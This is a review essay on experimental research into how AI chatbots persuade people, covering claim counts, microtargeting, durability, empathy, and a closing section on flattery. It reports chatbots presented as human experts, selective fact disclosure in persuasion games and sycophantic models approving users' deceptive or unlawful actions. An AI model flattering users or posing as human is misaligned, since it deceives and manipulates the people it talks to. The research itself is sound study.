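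In the 2025 study, persuasion also rose by more than the added claims would predict. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 pp and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 pp. The remaining 2 pp presumably came from something else about the chosen replies, unless the first few claims in a conversation add far more than later ones. The number of claims explained only 44 percent of the variation in effects across the study's conditions.

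### Why more claims might persuade

There are three possible reasons why a larger number of claims would persuade people, and they predict different things.

The simplest explanation is that each claim adds something. A participant who learns that a policy saves money supports it a little more, and a little more again after learning that it has worked elsewhere. If so, support should rise fairly steadily during the conversation.

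Another possibility is that most claims do nothing for a particular listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to them. For the nurse who drives to a night shift, the fact that counts might be that the charge ends at seven. Twenty figures on air quality wouldn't replace it. If every claim has the same chance *q* of being the one that matters, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is

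1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With *q* at 9 percent, 12 claims would include a decisive one for about 68 percent of listeners, and 37 claims for about 97 percent. The second figure is 1.43 times the first, which is also the ratio between the effects of the unconstrained and constrained AI (13.9 and 9.7 pp). Because *q* was chosen to produce this match, the match is not evidence for the explanation. If the explanation is right, an AI that doubled its output to 74 claims would gain almost nothing, because nearly everyone would already have heard the claim that mattered to them.

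This explanation also fits the coached debaters' results. To reach 68 percent of listeners with 4.6 claims, they would need a *q* of about 22 percent, more than twice the AI's. They had researched the issues for many hours and read each reply closely, so they might well have managed that. If so, the AI made up for choosing its claims less well by making more of them.

The remaining explanation is that listeners treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, whether or not they examine any of them. This can be reasonable when the speaker is a person. Someone who produces 37 relevant facts in fifteen minutes has probably studied the subject, and a position with that many facts behind it is more likely to be right than one with two. The inference fails with an AI, which can effortlessly produce a long list for either side of almost any question.

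Measuring opinion during the conversation helps a little in distinguishing these explanations. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. They used an algorithm to sort 84 of these sequences of ratings into two groups by similarity. In one group, of 44 people, belief barely moved. In the other, of 40, it moved about eleven times as far on average, with a large early shift and then a partial drift back.

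Some people's opinions jump early and others' don't move at all, which doesn't look like persuasion building up steadily with each claim. An early jump could come from a claim that happens to matter to the person, or from an immediate impression that the AI knows its subject. People who don't move may have found no claim decisive, or they may just not change their minds in a short chat with a stranger.

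The evidence is thin, however, because the conversations were short, the sample was small, and Moore and colleagues didn't count claims. Because the algorithm grouped people by how their beliefs moved, some of the drift back may be regression to the mean. Rating their beliefs repeatedly could also change how people respond, for example by making them want to appear consistent.

### Number against quality

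In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments works as a persuasive cue. They gave students either three or nine arguments for a proposal. The arguments were all strong or all weak, and the proposal either would or wouldn't affect the students personally.

When the proposal didn't affect them, students agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak. When it did affect them, nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones. Affected students apparently read the arguments and held the weak ones against the proposal, while the others mainly noticed how many there were.

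So persuasion can rise with the number of claims either because careful readers find the arguments strong or because casual readers are swayed by more arguments of any quality. An AI whose claims are mostly relevant and plausible will look equally successful with both kinds of reader. Adding weak claims would help distinguish the two explanations, but the AI experiments varied the number of claims without deliberately varying their quality in this way.

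Participants in the AI experiments resemble Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students in that they didn't choose their question. But they spent 14 minutes reading and typing replies, which takes more thought than glancing at a page. Many of them probably checked the claims that touched on something they knew and gave the AI credit for the rest without checking.

The written arguments from 1984 also differ from fact-checkable claims, since one argument may contain four claims or none. If an AI answers one objection with six statistics, a listener would count one argument, while the fact-checking software would count six claims.

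### How long the change lasts

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions last longer when people form them through careful thought. If so, how quickly the persuasive effect fades is indirect evidence of how carefully people thought about the claims.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate the same policies again, a median of 10 months after the conversations in the first two experiments and 5 months after those in the third. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15 percent of its original size. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

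The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it kept shrinking by about 60 percent each month, only about 1 percent would be left after five months. The results would fit better with a large part of the effect disappearing within weeks and a small part lasting. The lasting part could come from people who weighed a claim and accepted it, and the rest from people who were impressed at the time.

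The effects may have faded for more ordinary reasons, since people forget figures and go back to friends and newspapers that give them the other side. The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially, although the debaters made only a small fraction as many claims as the AI, so overwhelming people with facts can't be the only reason for the fading. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up when they registered the study, and people who answer a survey many months later may differ from those who don't.

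Evidence can produce a more lasting change, as it did over two months in the earlier conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues. Those participants had chosen the conspiracy theory themselves, so they had more reason to follow the argument closely than someone assigned a question about the pension age by software. Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict this difference in how long the change lasts.

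But the outcomes differ too. A person who learns that a particular photograph was fake loses a reason to believe in the plot, and forgetting the details of the chat doesn't restore it. Support for a higher pension age depends on how a person weighs many considerations, and the person can go back to weighing them as before, even if they still accept every figure the AI gave.

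## Whether arguments need to be tailored to the person

If only one claim in a long list changes a listener's mind, a persuader who knew which one could leave out the rest. Campaigns have tried to buy that knowledge. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election, and journalists later wrote a great deal about the power of such methods. A language model makes this kind of targeting much cheaper because it can write a different message for every voter.

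Researchers use "personalization" to mean both microtargeting, which may rely on demographic data or personality, and answering the reasons a person gives. The nurse's age and party are very weak evidence of her working hours, so an AI that guesses from such data may do much worse than one that responds to what she tells it.

### Messages written from a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested demographic and political data on 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves of the kind that campaigns can find in voter databases, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages drew on between one and nine of the participant's real attributes, some on incorrect attributes, and some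 on none at all. A control group read no message. The persuasive effects, in pp, were:

| Issue | Correct profile | Incorrect profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The generic message did best on average, although its lead over the correctly targeted one could easily be chance (P = 0.226). The 95 percent interval for the benefit of targeting, calculated from that P-value, is roughly −3.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Each extra attribute used in targeting added 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and messages based on one attribute did about as well as messages based on nine.

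GPT-4 did change its messages to suit the profile. People who got a correctly targeted message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for why this didn't make the messages more persuasive. The best case for a policy may be much the same for everybody. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured a group's typical view but written to a stereotype, which might put off a Democrat who doesn't hold the typical Democratic view.

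These were single messages from a 2023 model, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected that personalization might help more in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that in their 2025 study by adding personal information to the chatbot's instructions, to the conversations used to train it, or to the separate model that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. The information always included the participant's first rating and written reasons. The last two methods added nine items, such as political knowledge and how important the person found the issue.

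Averaged over all three, personalization added 0.43 pp (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method in any of the studies added more than 1 pp. The average gain is reliably above zero but small compared with the average effect of 9.4 pp. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 pp, about five times as much as personalization.

### Matched to a personality

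Experiments that tailor messages to personality have had more favourable results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that personalized messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones across four studies totalling 1,788 participants. In the first study, 120 people compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had written for opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. They rated which was more effective, then took a personality test.

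More extraverted people preferred the extraverted advertisement, and each standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference 0.40 standard deviations stronger. The figures were 0.36 for openness to experience and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness showed no significant match. When Matz and colleagues repeated the test with 471 people, the figures were 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. Some participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and this made no significant difference.

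People can prefer one advertisement to another without wanting the product or changing their minds about a policy. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also used judgments of persuasiveness to test political advertisements matched to personality. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, because earlier experiments had shown that they can differ.

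Comparing only matched and mismatched messages can make tailoring look more useful than it is. Participants in the iPhone experiment chose between a matched advertisement and a mismatched one, without a good general advertisement as a comparison. In Hackenburg and Margetts' results on NATO, messages with a correct profile had an effect of 5.62 percentage points and messages with an incorrect profile 0.96, so an experiment with only those two conditions would have shown a large, statistically significant benefit from targeting. But the generic message had an effect of 8.37 points. A message based on the wrong profile can be less persuasive than a generic one even when a message based on the right profile is no more persuasive.

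*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer experiments that asked people to donate to charity. Falsely personalized appeals consistently did worse than the others. Correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, possibly because the writers and readers in the second study were better aligned. A campaign with out-of-date or wrongly inferred data could therefore do worse than one with no data. Hackenburg and Margetts don't think their result settles the matter against personalization either. They agreed with Teeny and Matz's warning against that reading in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024).

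### GPT-4 in a debate

The best-known evidence for microtargeting in conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). They had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms in timed rounds of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

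The researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The reference was a human opponent without personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

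An 81 percent rise in odds means odds of 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4 percent. If a debate against GPT-4 with personal data and a debate against a human differ in persuasiveness, GPT-4's will be the more persuasive one about 64 times in 100. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 percent more people.

GPT-4 with data significantly outperformed the human baseline, and GPT-4 without data didn't. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review that covered an early version of the study, took this as a sign that personalization was crucial. But the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 may not itself be significant, so the researchers have to compare them directly to find out whether the data helped.

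The published paper did report such a comparison, with a P-value of 0.04, but that value came from a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected it to 0.07 in *Author Correction*. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. The researchers now urge caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalization alone, but still conclude that GPT-4 with personal data outperforms humans.

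The corrected result allows for anything from no benefit to a very large one, so it doesn't contradict the small gain Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. With only 150 debates in each of the four conditions, the experiment couldn't have detected a gain that small. The design also differs in ways that could make personal data more valuable. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Participants had to defend a side they might not believe in, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards that side. A small advantage in this experiment may therefore partly reflect how well an opponent stopped people from persuading themselves of the side they were defending.

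The text of the debates shows little sign that GPT-4 used the personal data. Its word choice, tone and readability were very similar with and without it. These measures could miss differences in which arguments it chose, which is where microtargeting should have its effect.

### Answering what a person says

In their 2024 study of conspiracy believers, Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because the counterevidence wasn't compelling or tailored enough. Believers often know obscure details that a sceptic hasn't heard of and can't rebut on the spot. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the research took place, describes the proposed remedy as personalized arguments and access to a vast amount of information, both of which a language model can supply.

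GPT-4 Turbo responded to the specific evidence each participant had written down. Someone who believed that a photograph proved a plot, for example, could get an answer about that photograph. The lasting drop in belief averaged about 20 percent, so most of the original belief remained. "It's not a miracle cure," Costello said in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

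That study doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, because everyone in the treatment group got tailored answers and the control group talked about something else. A later experiment varied eight features of the dialogue, but the most direct comparison of tailored and fixed evidence comes from two news events.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the assassination attempt and 1,042 who held them about Kirk's killing. Half of the participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue them out of the theory using evidence. A quarter read a fixed list of 15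 fact-checked pieces of information with citations from news organisations. The other quarter discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The table shows the fall in belief, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with the chat about pets. The figures for the list come from subtracting one published comparison from another.

| Belief | Trump: dialogue | Trump: list | Kirk: dialogue | Kirk: list |
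|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory | 6.95 | 1.35 | 7.48 | 1.00 |
| There was a cover-up or conspiracy | 6.96 | 3.76 | 7.46 | 1.54 |
| There were hidden factors | 7.56 | 3.06 | 7.64 | 1.41 |

On the participant's own theory, the dialogue outperformed the list by 5.60 points in the Trump experiment (95 percent confidence interval 1.48 to 9.72) and 6.48 points in the Kirk experiment (3.43 to 9.52). In the Trump experiment, the list did relatively better on the general questions about a cover-up and hidden factors than on the person's own theory, perhaps because a general list often misses someone's particular reason for believing something. The pattern is much weaker in the Kirk data, and nobody has tested whether it could be due to chance.

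The Kirk result is more reliable than the Trump result. The researchers registered its main analyses in advance, and its sample was more than twice as large. In the Trump experiment, 32 people abandoned the persuasive dialogue, while nobody abandoned the list. If those who left were the hardest to persuade, the dialogue would look more effective than it was. Costello and colleagues counted them as people who hadn't changed their minds, and the dialogue still had an advantage over the list. Under a harsher worst-case calculation, the Trump experiment was too small to rule out no difference between the dialogue and the list, but the main Kirk comparisons still favoured the dialogue.

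A factual advantage can't easily explain these results. When the Trump experiment began, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the AI had little more to offer than the list did. It relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It asked more open questions, pointed people to credible sources more often, and put more emphasis on caution when little is known. It was still as effective, within the margin of error, as the better-informed AI in the Kirk experiment.

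But the dialogue differed from the list in more than its tailoring. It lasted 6.9 minutes on average. The AI was polite, acknowledged people's suspicions and aimed to change their minds, while the list only gave information. Costello and colleagues suggest varying the degree of tailoring in future work, which would help separate its effect from that of the other differences. They also warn that bad actors could use the same approach to strengthen belief in a new conspiracy theory.

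The untailored list of facts did better when the question was trust in the official explanation. The Kirk dialogue raised that trust by 5.13 points compared with the chat about pets, but its 2.20-point advantage over the list was not significant. A general account of the evidence may be enough to make the official version more credible, even if it doesn't answer a person's reasons for preferring another one.

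A 2022 study also favours the list. Its chatbot explained the safety of genetically modified food and did no better than a list of the same arguments, according to Brewminate, a history and current affairs website. Readers can search a list for the argument that answers their doubt, but this works only if the list contains it. That is more likely for a familiar scientific topic than for a theory someone has just put together from a video.

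### What a conversation already provides

In two 2025 studies on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting with an AI. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 pp (41 percent) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 pp (52 percent) with GPT-4.5. Dividing the points by the percentages gives an effect of about 7 pp for each fixed message. The messages therefore achieved at least about two thirds of the effect of conversation without responding to the reader.

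The remaining third includes whatever the AI gained by answering people's reasons, but also the effects of longer contact, additional claims and a friendlier exchange. In the two studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These studies were much smaller than the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, and a gain of 3 pp is easy to miss in a small sample. The form of interaction may also have given the AI less chance to respond.

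In the experiment that found a gain of 0.43 pp from personalization, the AI without personal information was also in a conversation with the person. The nurse could mention her night shift in her first message, and the AI could respond to it immediately. Giving the AI her written reasons in advance mostly told it what it would soon have learned anyway. The 0.43 pp therefore measures the value of extra information about a person who is already talking, and we can learn little from it about the value of answering her.

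A single message can't adapt in this way, so Hackenburg and Margetts' 2024 result needs a different explanation. GPT-4 had only a profile of each reader, and using it gave no clear persuasive advantage. The simplest interpretation is that demographic data is a poor guide to people's reasons.

The idea that each claim has some chance *q* of being the one that matters to a listener shows when better aim should help. At the earlier illustrative value of 9 percent per claim, the share of listeners reached would be:

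| Claims in the conversation | q = 9% | q = 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 6 | 43% | 70% |
| 37 | 97% | 99.9% |

Doubling *q* helps a lot when a persuader can make only three claims, but little when it can make 37, because almost everyone will find something persuasive in a list that long. GPT-4's replies in the debates were short, which puts it closer to the top row and may be why personal data seemed to help it more.

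The 2025 conversations averaged 5.6 claims, close to the middle row, so there was plenty of room to improve by choosing claims that better suited each person. But personalization added only 0.43 pp to an effect of about 9.4 pp. That is an increase of less than 5 percent, equivalent in this model to raising *q* from 9 to about 9.5 percent. Either the personal information was little help in predicting which claims would matter, or the AI had already learned this from the conversation. The model assumes that every claim has the same independent chance, so these numbers show only roughly how making more claims and choosing them better can substitute for each other.

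An experiment could test whether an AI is more persuasive when it answers people's own objections. One group would get replies to their own objections, and another would get replies to objections that a different participant had raised on the same issue, with similar length, tone and number of claims. The second group would probably notice that the AI was ignoring them and might find it rude. In a less obvious version, the AI would politely acknowledge each objection and then continue with a standard case.

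### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

Tailoring an argument well seems to require working out what the other person knows and wants. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, uses this ability to plan what to say.

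In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target is missing four. The researchers set up the facts so that the target prefers a different proposal from the persuader's at the start, and would also do so if it knew everything. It prefers the persuader's proposal only after learning two particular facts.

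In an invented game of this kind, the persuader wants proposal A. The target values safety, speed and public trust equally, and treats an unknown effect as zero. A question mark shows a fact the target doesn't know at first.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at first | After the two right facts | With every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 (?) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +1 (?) | +1 (?) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
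| C | +1 | +1 | −1 (?) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

To win, the persuader has to mention that A improves speed and that C damages trust, without mentioning B. Everything it says can be true, but it loses if it reveals all the facts.

Moore and colleagues first tested persuaders on a computer program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. Only relevant facts could change its choice, so charm and eloquence had no effect. In one condition, the persuader could see the program's knowledge and values. In the other, the persuader had to ask about them or infer them. o3 did extremely well when it could see them, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

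The result changed when people replaced the program as targets. In one experiment they played a role with assigned values, and in another they acted on their own beliefs. With human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the target's information. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people through rhetoric and other means without planning around their state of mind. They think people's cooperativeness and openness to rhetoric made this possible.

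This helps explain why a persuasive AI might gain little from a profile. A model that doesn't plan around someone's beliefs may not be able to use a list of their characteristics. It can still answer an objection they have typed out, since that requires only a relevant reply. Most AI persuasion experiments make this easy by asking participants to write down their reasons before the chat. Outside an experiment, people may keep their real reasons to themselves, and an AI that has to ask the right questions to uncover them could be at a disadvantage.

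The evidence on planning comes from one model in an artificial game, and newer models may plan better. In the game, knowing what the target knew and wanted raised o3's performance against the program from chance to near its best, while knowing someone's age, party and education has so far added very little. A persuader with access to a person's past conversations could have a much better idea of what that person knows and wants.

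## What rapport, empathy and flattery add

When the nurse types out her objection to the driving charge, a chatbot will usually thank her and say her worry makes sense before making its case. She may well enjoy the exchange, but that doesn't mean the courtesy makes her more likely to support the charge. The clearest evidence on whether it does comes from an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people without using facts.

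### Persuading without evidence

In the main experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had 1,297 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4. The eight arms included the standard debunking conversation, which lowered belief by 10.9 points, and several versions that changed one thing about it:

| Change to the standard conversation | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|
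| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | Yes |
| Participants had to debate the AI | Yes |
| The AI gave information without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI kept its replies short | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without any counterevidence | No |

The evidence-free AI could still sympathise, ask questions and appeal to people's feelings, but it didn't persuade them. This fits the view that evidence is what makes AI conversations persuasive. So does the result for the short version, which still worked with half the words and much less warmth.

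Warmth alone might have added a few points without the experiment detecting it, but probably not half of the full effect. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error was therefore about 2.3 points, and the 95 percent interval around a result of zero would run from roughly −4.5 to 4.5.

Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view, changed their minds more. That is hard to explain if the AI succeeded by getting people to lower their guard. Costello and colleagues also found that reasoning was the only strategy whose presence significantly accounted for the change in belief, and people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison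 between arms.

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, though, so warmth is less likely to change belief in them. An AI that tries to talk someone out of a theory about a faked photograph without discussing the photograph may also seem evasive, so removing the evidence may have made the AI less credible too. Warmth is more likely to persuade people on questions like whether to keep the monarchy, where they can disagree without disputing any fact.

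### Who seems to be speaking

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people open up to a chatbot because nobody is there to judge them, or respond only to what feels like understanding from another person. GPT-4o used facts and evidence to argue with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. The researchers randomly introduced it as an AI or as an expert, and randomly gave it a more or less human tone. Neither the introduction nor the tone made a significant difference.

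In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in the other claims by about 6. These are before-to-after changes, so some of each may be regression to the mean, but that would affect all the versions alike. The disguise only partly worked, since 45 percent of the people who talked to the "expert" later described it as human and 21 percent said it might have been an AI.

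The result was different for conspiracy theories about Covid-19. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 554 people in which the chatbot was persuasive even when labelled as AI, but more so when labelled as human. The effect was 7.9 percentage points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95 percent interval 2.6 to 9.2).

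Participants also rated how neutral the speaker seemed and how much it threatened their freedom to decide and their self-image. They rated the human-labelled speaker as more neutral and less threatening in both respects. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about 3.9 points of the gap, while the two kinds of threat made no clear contribution. These results fit poorly with the idea that people yield more easily when a conversation spares them embarrassment. The neutrality ratings also reverse the usual finding, which *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites from earlier work, that people see AI sources as less biased than human ones.

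The label may not have caused the gap. The study used a second model to rewrite replies to sound like a busy human expert, and it seems to have done this only for the human-labelled chatbot. The rewriting reduced the information, added small mistakes, and removed compliments, sympathetic remarks about the reader's view and summaries of what the reader had said. If only that chatbot's replies were rewritten, the more persuasive chatbot had less empathy and less flattery. Its bluntness may have helped, or the human label may have outweighed the loss of courtesy. Boissin and colleagues varied label and tone separately and found no effect of either, so it is harder to credit either one alone.

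A larger experiment found no advantage in posing as a person. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. It told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, so posing as human is unlikely to add more than about 0.07 points. The chatbot's total effect was 0.36 points.

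### Liking the partner

People's ratings of their conversation partners show that they notice warmth. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) limited the AI to human speed and length, participants felt less understood and less informed. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers. But they also rated it higher on almost everything else, including every mechanism the researchers had listed in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that some of these higher ratings reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

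*DeliberationBench* compared six models, which talked to 4,088 Americans in all, and found no significant difference in how far they changed people's beliefs, even though people enjoyed talking to some much more than others. Participants found DeepSeek-V3 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most such qualities. The researchers compared belief change one topic at a time, so they could have missed small differences between models.

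Results for human persuaders are similar. In the experiments that compared them with AI, humans said they relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those led by information. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who led with stories may have been good at telling them or may have had no facts to offer. *Listen for a change?* avoids this problem with a field experiment that assigned listening at random. Listening made people like the canvasser more but did not make them more persuaded.

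Chatbots nevertheless often use sympathetic phrases. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, gave three models posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them and mark the replies that changed their mind. Software sorted the language of the models' and people's replies into nine kinds, such as sharing knowledge, showing trust and expressing similarity. Nearly all the models' replies showed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Among the human replies that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second least common of the nine, while knowledge and similarity appeared more often than in human replies generally.

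When Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers successful human replies beside the models' replies, the workers judged the model's more likely to change the poster's view in 83 percent of cases. But the workers were guessing how someone else would react, and no poster read the models' replies. Chen and colleagues point out that judgments of a message's persuasiveness rarely correlate with its effect on attitudes. Sympathy may therefore make an argument look persuasive to a bystander without doing much to persuade the person it addresses. The three models tested (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5) are also old.

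### Deep canvassing by chatbot

In the doorstep experiments, the strongest evidence for rapport came from full deep canvassing conversations, which included open questions and an exchange of stories. Several teams have now had chatbots hold this kind of conversation.

*Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* reports an experiment with 1,108 Americans, half of whom talked to an AI about immigration and half about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0–100 scale. The immediate effects are about as large as those of Kalla and Broockman's canvassers among people who began a conversation, although the canvassers' 0.12 was an average over four and a half months.

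The researchers then searched the transcripts for predictors of attitude change. The best predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigrants, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict attitude change. This is the most favourable result for the tactics view in any of the AI experiments, but the researchers did not randomly assign the sequences. People who admit to knowing no immigrants may already be more willing to listen. Sceptics may be more likely to demand crime figures, which would make information look ineffective because it went to the people who were hardest to persuade.

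Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials for human canvassers, telling it to listen actively, acknowledge emotions, show some vulnerability and answer counterarguments. They compared the chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher describes gifted students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. They chose this video because it had worked well before. A control group watched an unrelated video.

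| | Straight after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 |

These are points on a five-point scale, which has a range of 4, so the chatbot's immediate effect corresponds to about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbot used a median of 258 words. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down and told to rely on facts wrote about 350 words per conversation and had an effect of 9.7 pp. At similar lengths, a canvassing manner and a factual one did about equally well. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments differ in country, issue, scale and control group, and Chen and colleagues' chatbot also made arguments. But it is a reason not to read the results on conspiracy theories as proof that only facts work. Over half of the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot remained after five weeks, compared with 36 to 42 percent for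 GPT-4o after one month in Hackenburg and colleagues (2025).

The video complicates this because it matched the chatbot without adapting to viewers or acknowledging their feelings. In a follow-up experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues replaced the video with ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and upgraded the chatbot to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The advertisements were more persuasive than the chatbot by 0.059 points on the five-point scale (P = 0.018), and about equally persuasive when the researchers counted only whether people supported the policy. If responsive, sympathetic conversation added much to the effect of the message, the chatbot should have clearly outperformed the advertisements.

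Durability also varies a good deal. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with people about transgender rights, using an approach modelled on deep canvassing and messages fitted to each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the measure, but much of the gain had faded a week later. The control group had no conversation, so some of the gain may come from six exchanges on the subject, whatever their style. More people dropped out of the conversation group (12.2 percent) than the control group (1.5 percent), though the results held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

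None of these experiments compared a warm chatbot with a cold one that had the same content. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* partly addresses this by using an equally polite AI chat about an apolitical topic as a control, so that the effect of politeness isn't mistaken for an effect of the message. To measure what rapport adds to the message, researchers would also need a version that makes the same arguments, at the same length, without the sympathy. The closest existing comparison is the 2025 test of eight instructions, including deep canvassing, in which the instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive.

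### Flattery

A persuader can show empathy and still disagree, but flattery is harder to combine with disagreement because the easiest way to please people is to tell them they are right, which chatbots often do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or lawbreaking. The models approved of behaviour such as forging a supervisor's signature in 47 percent of cases on average, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

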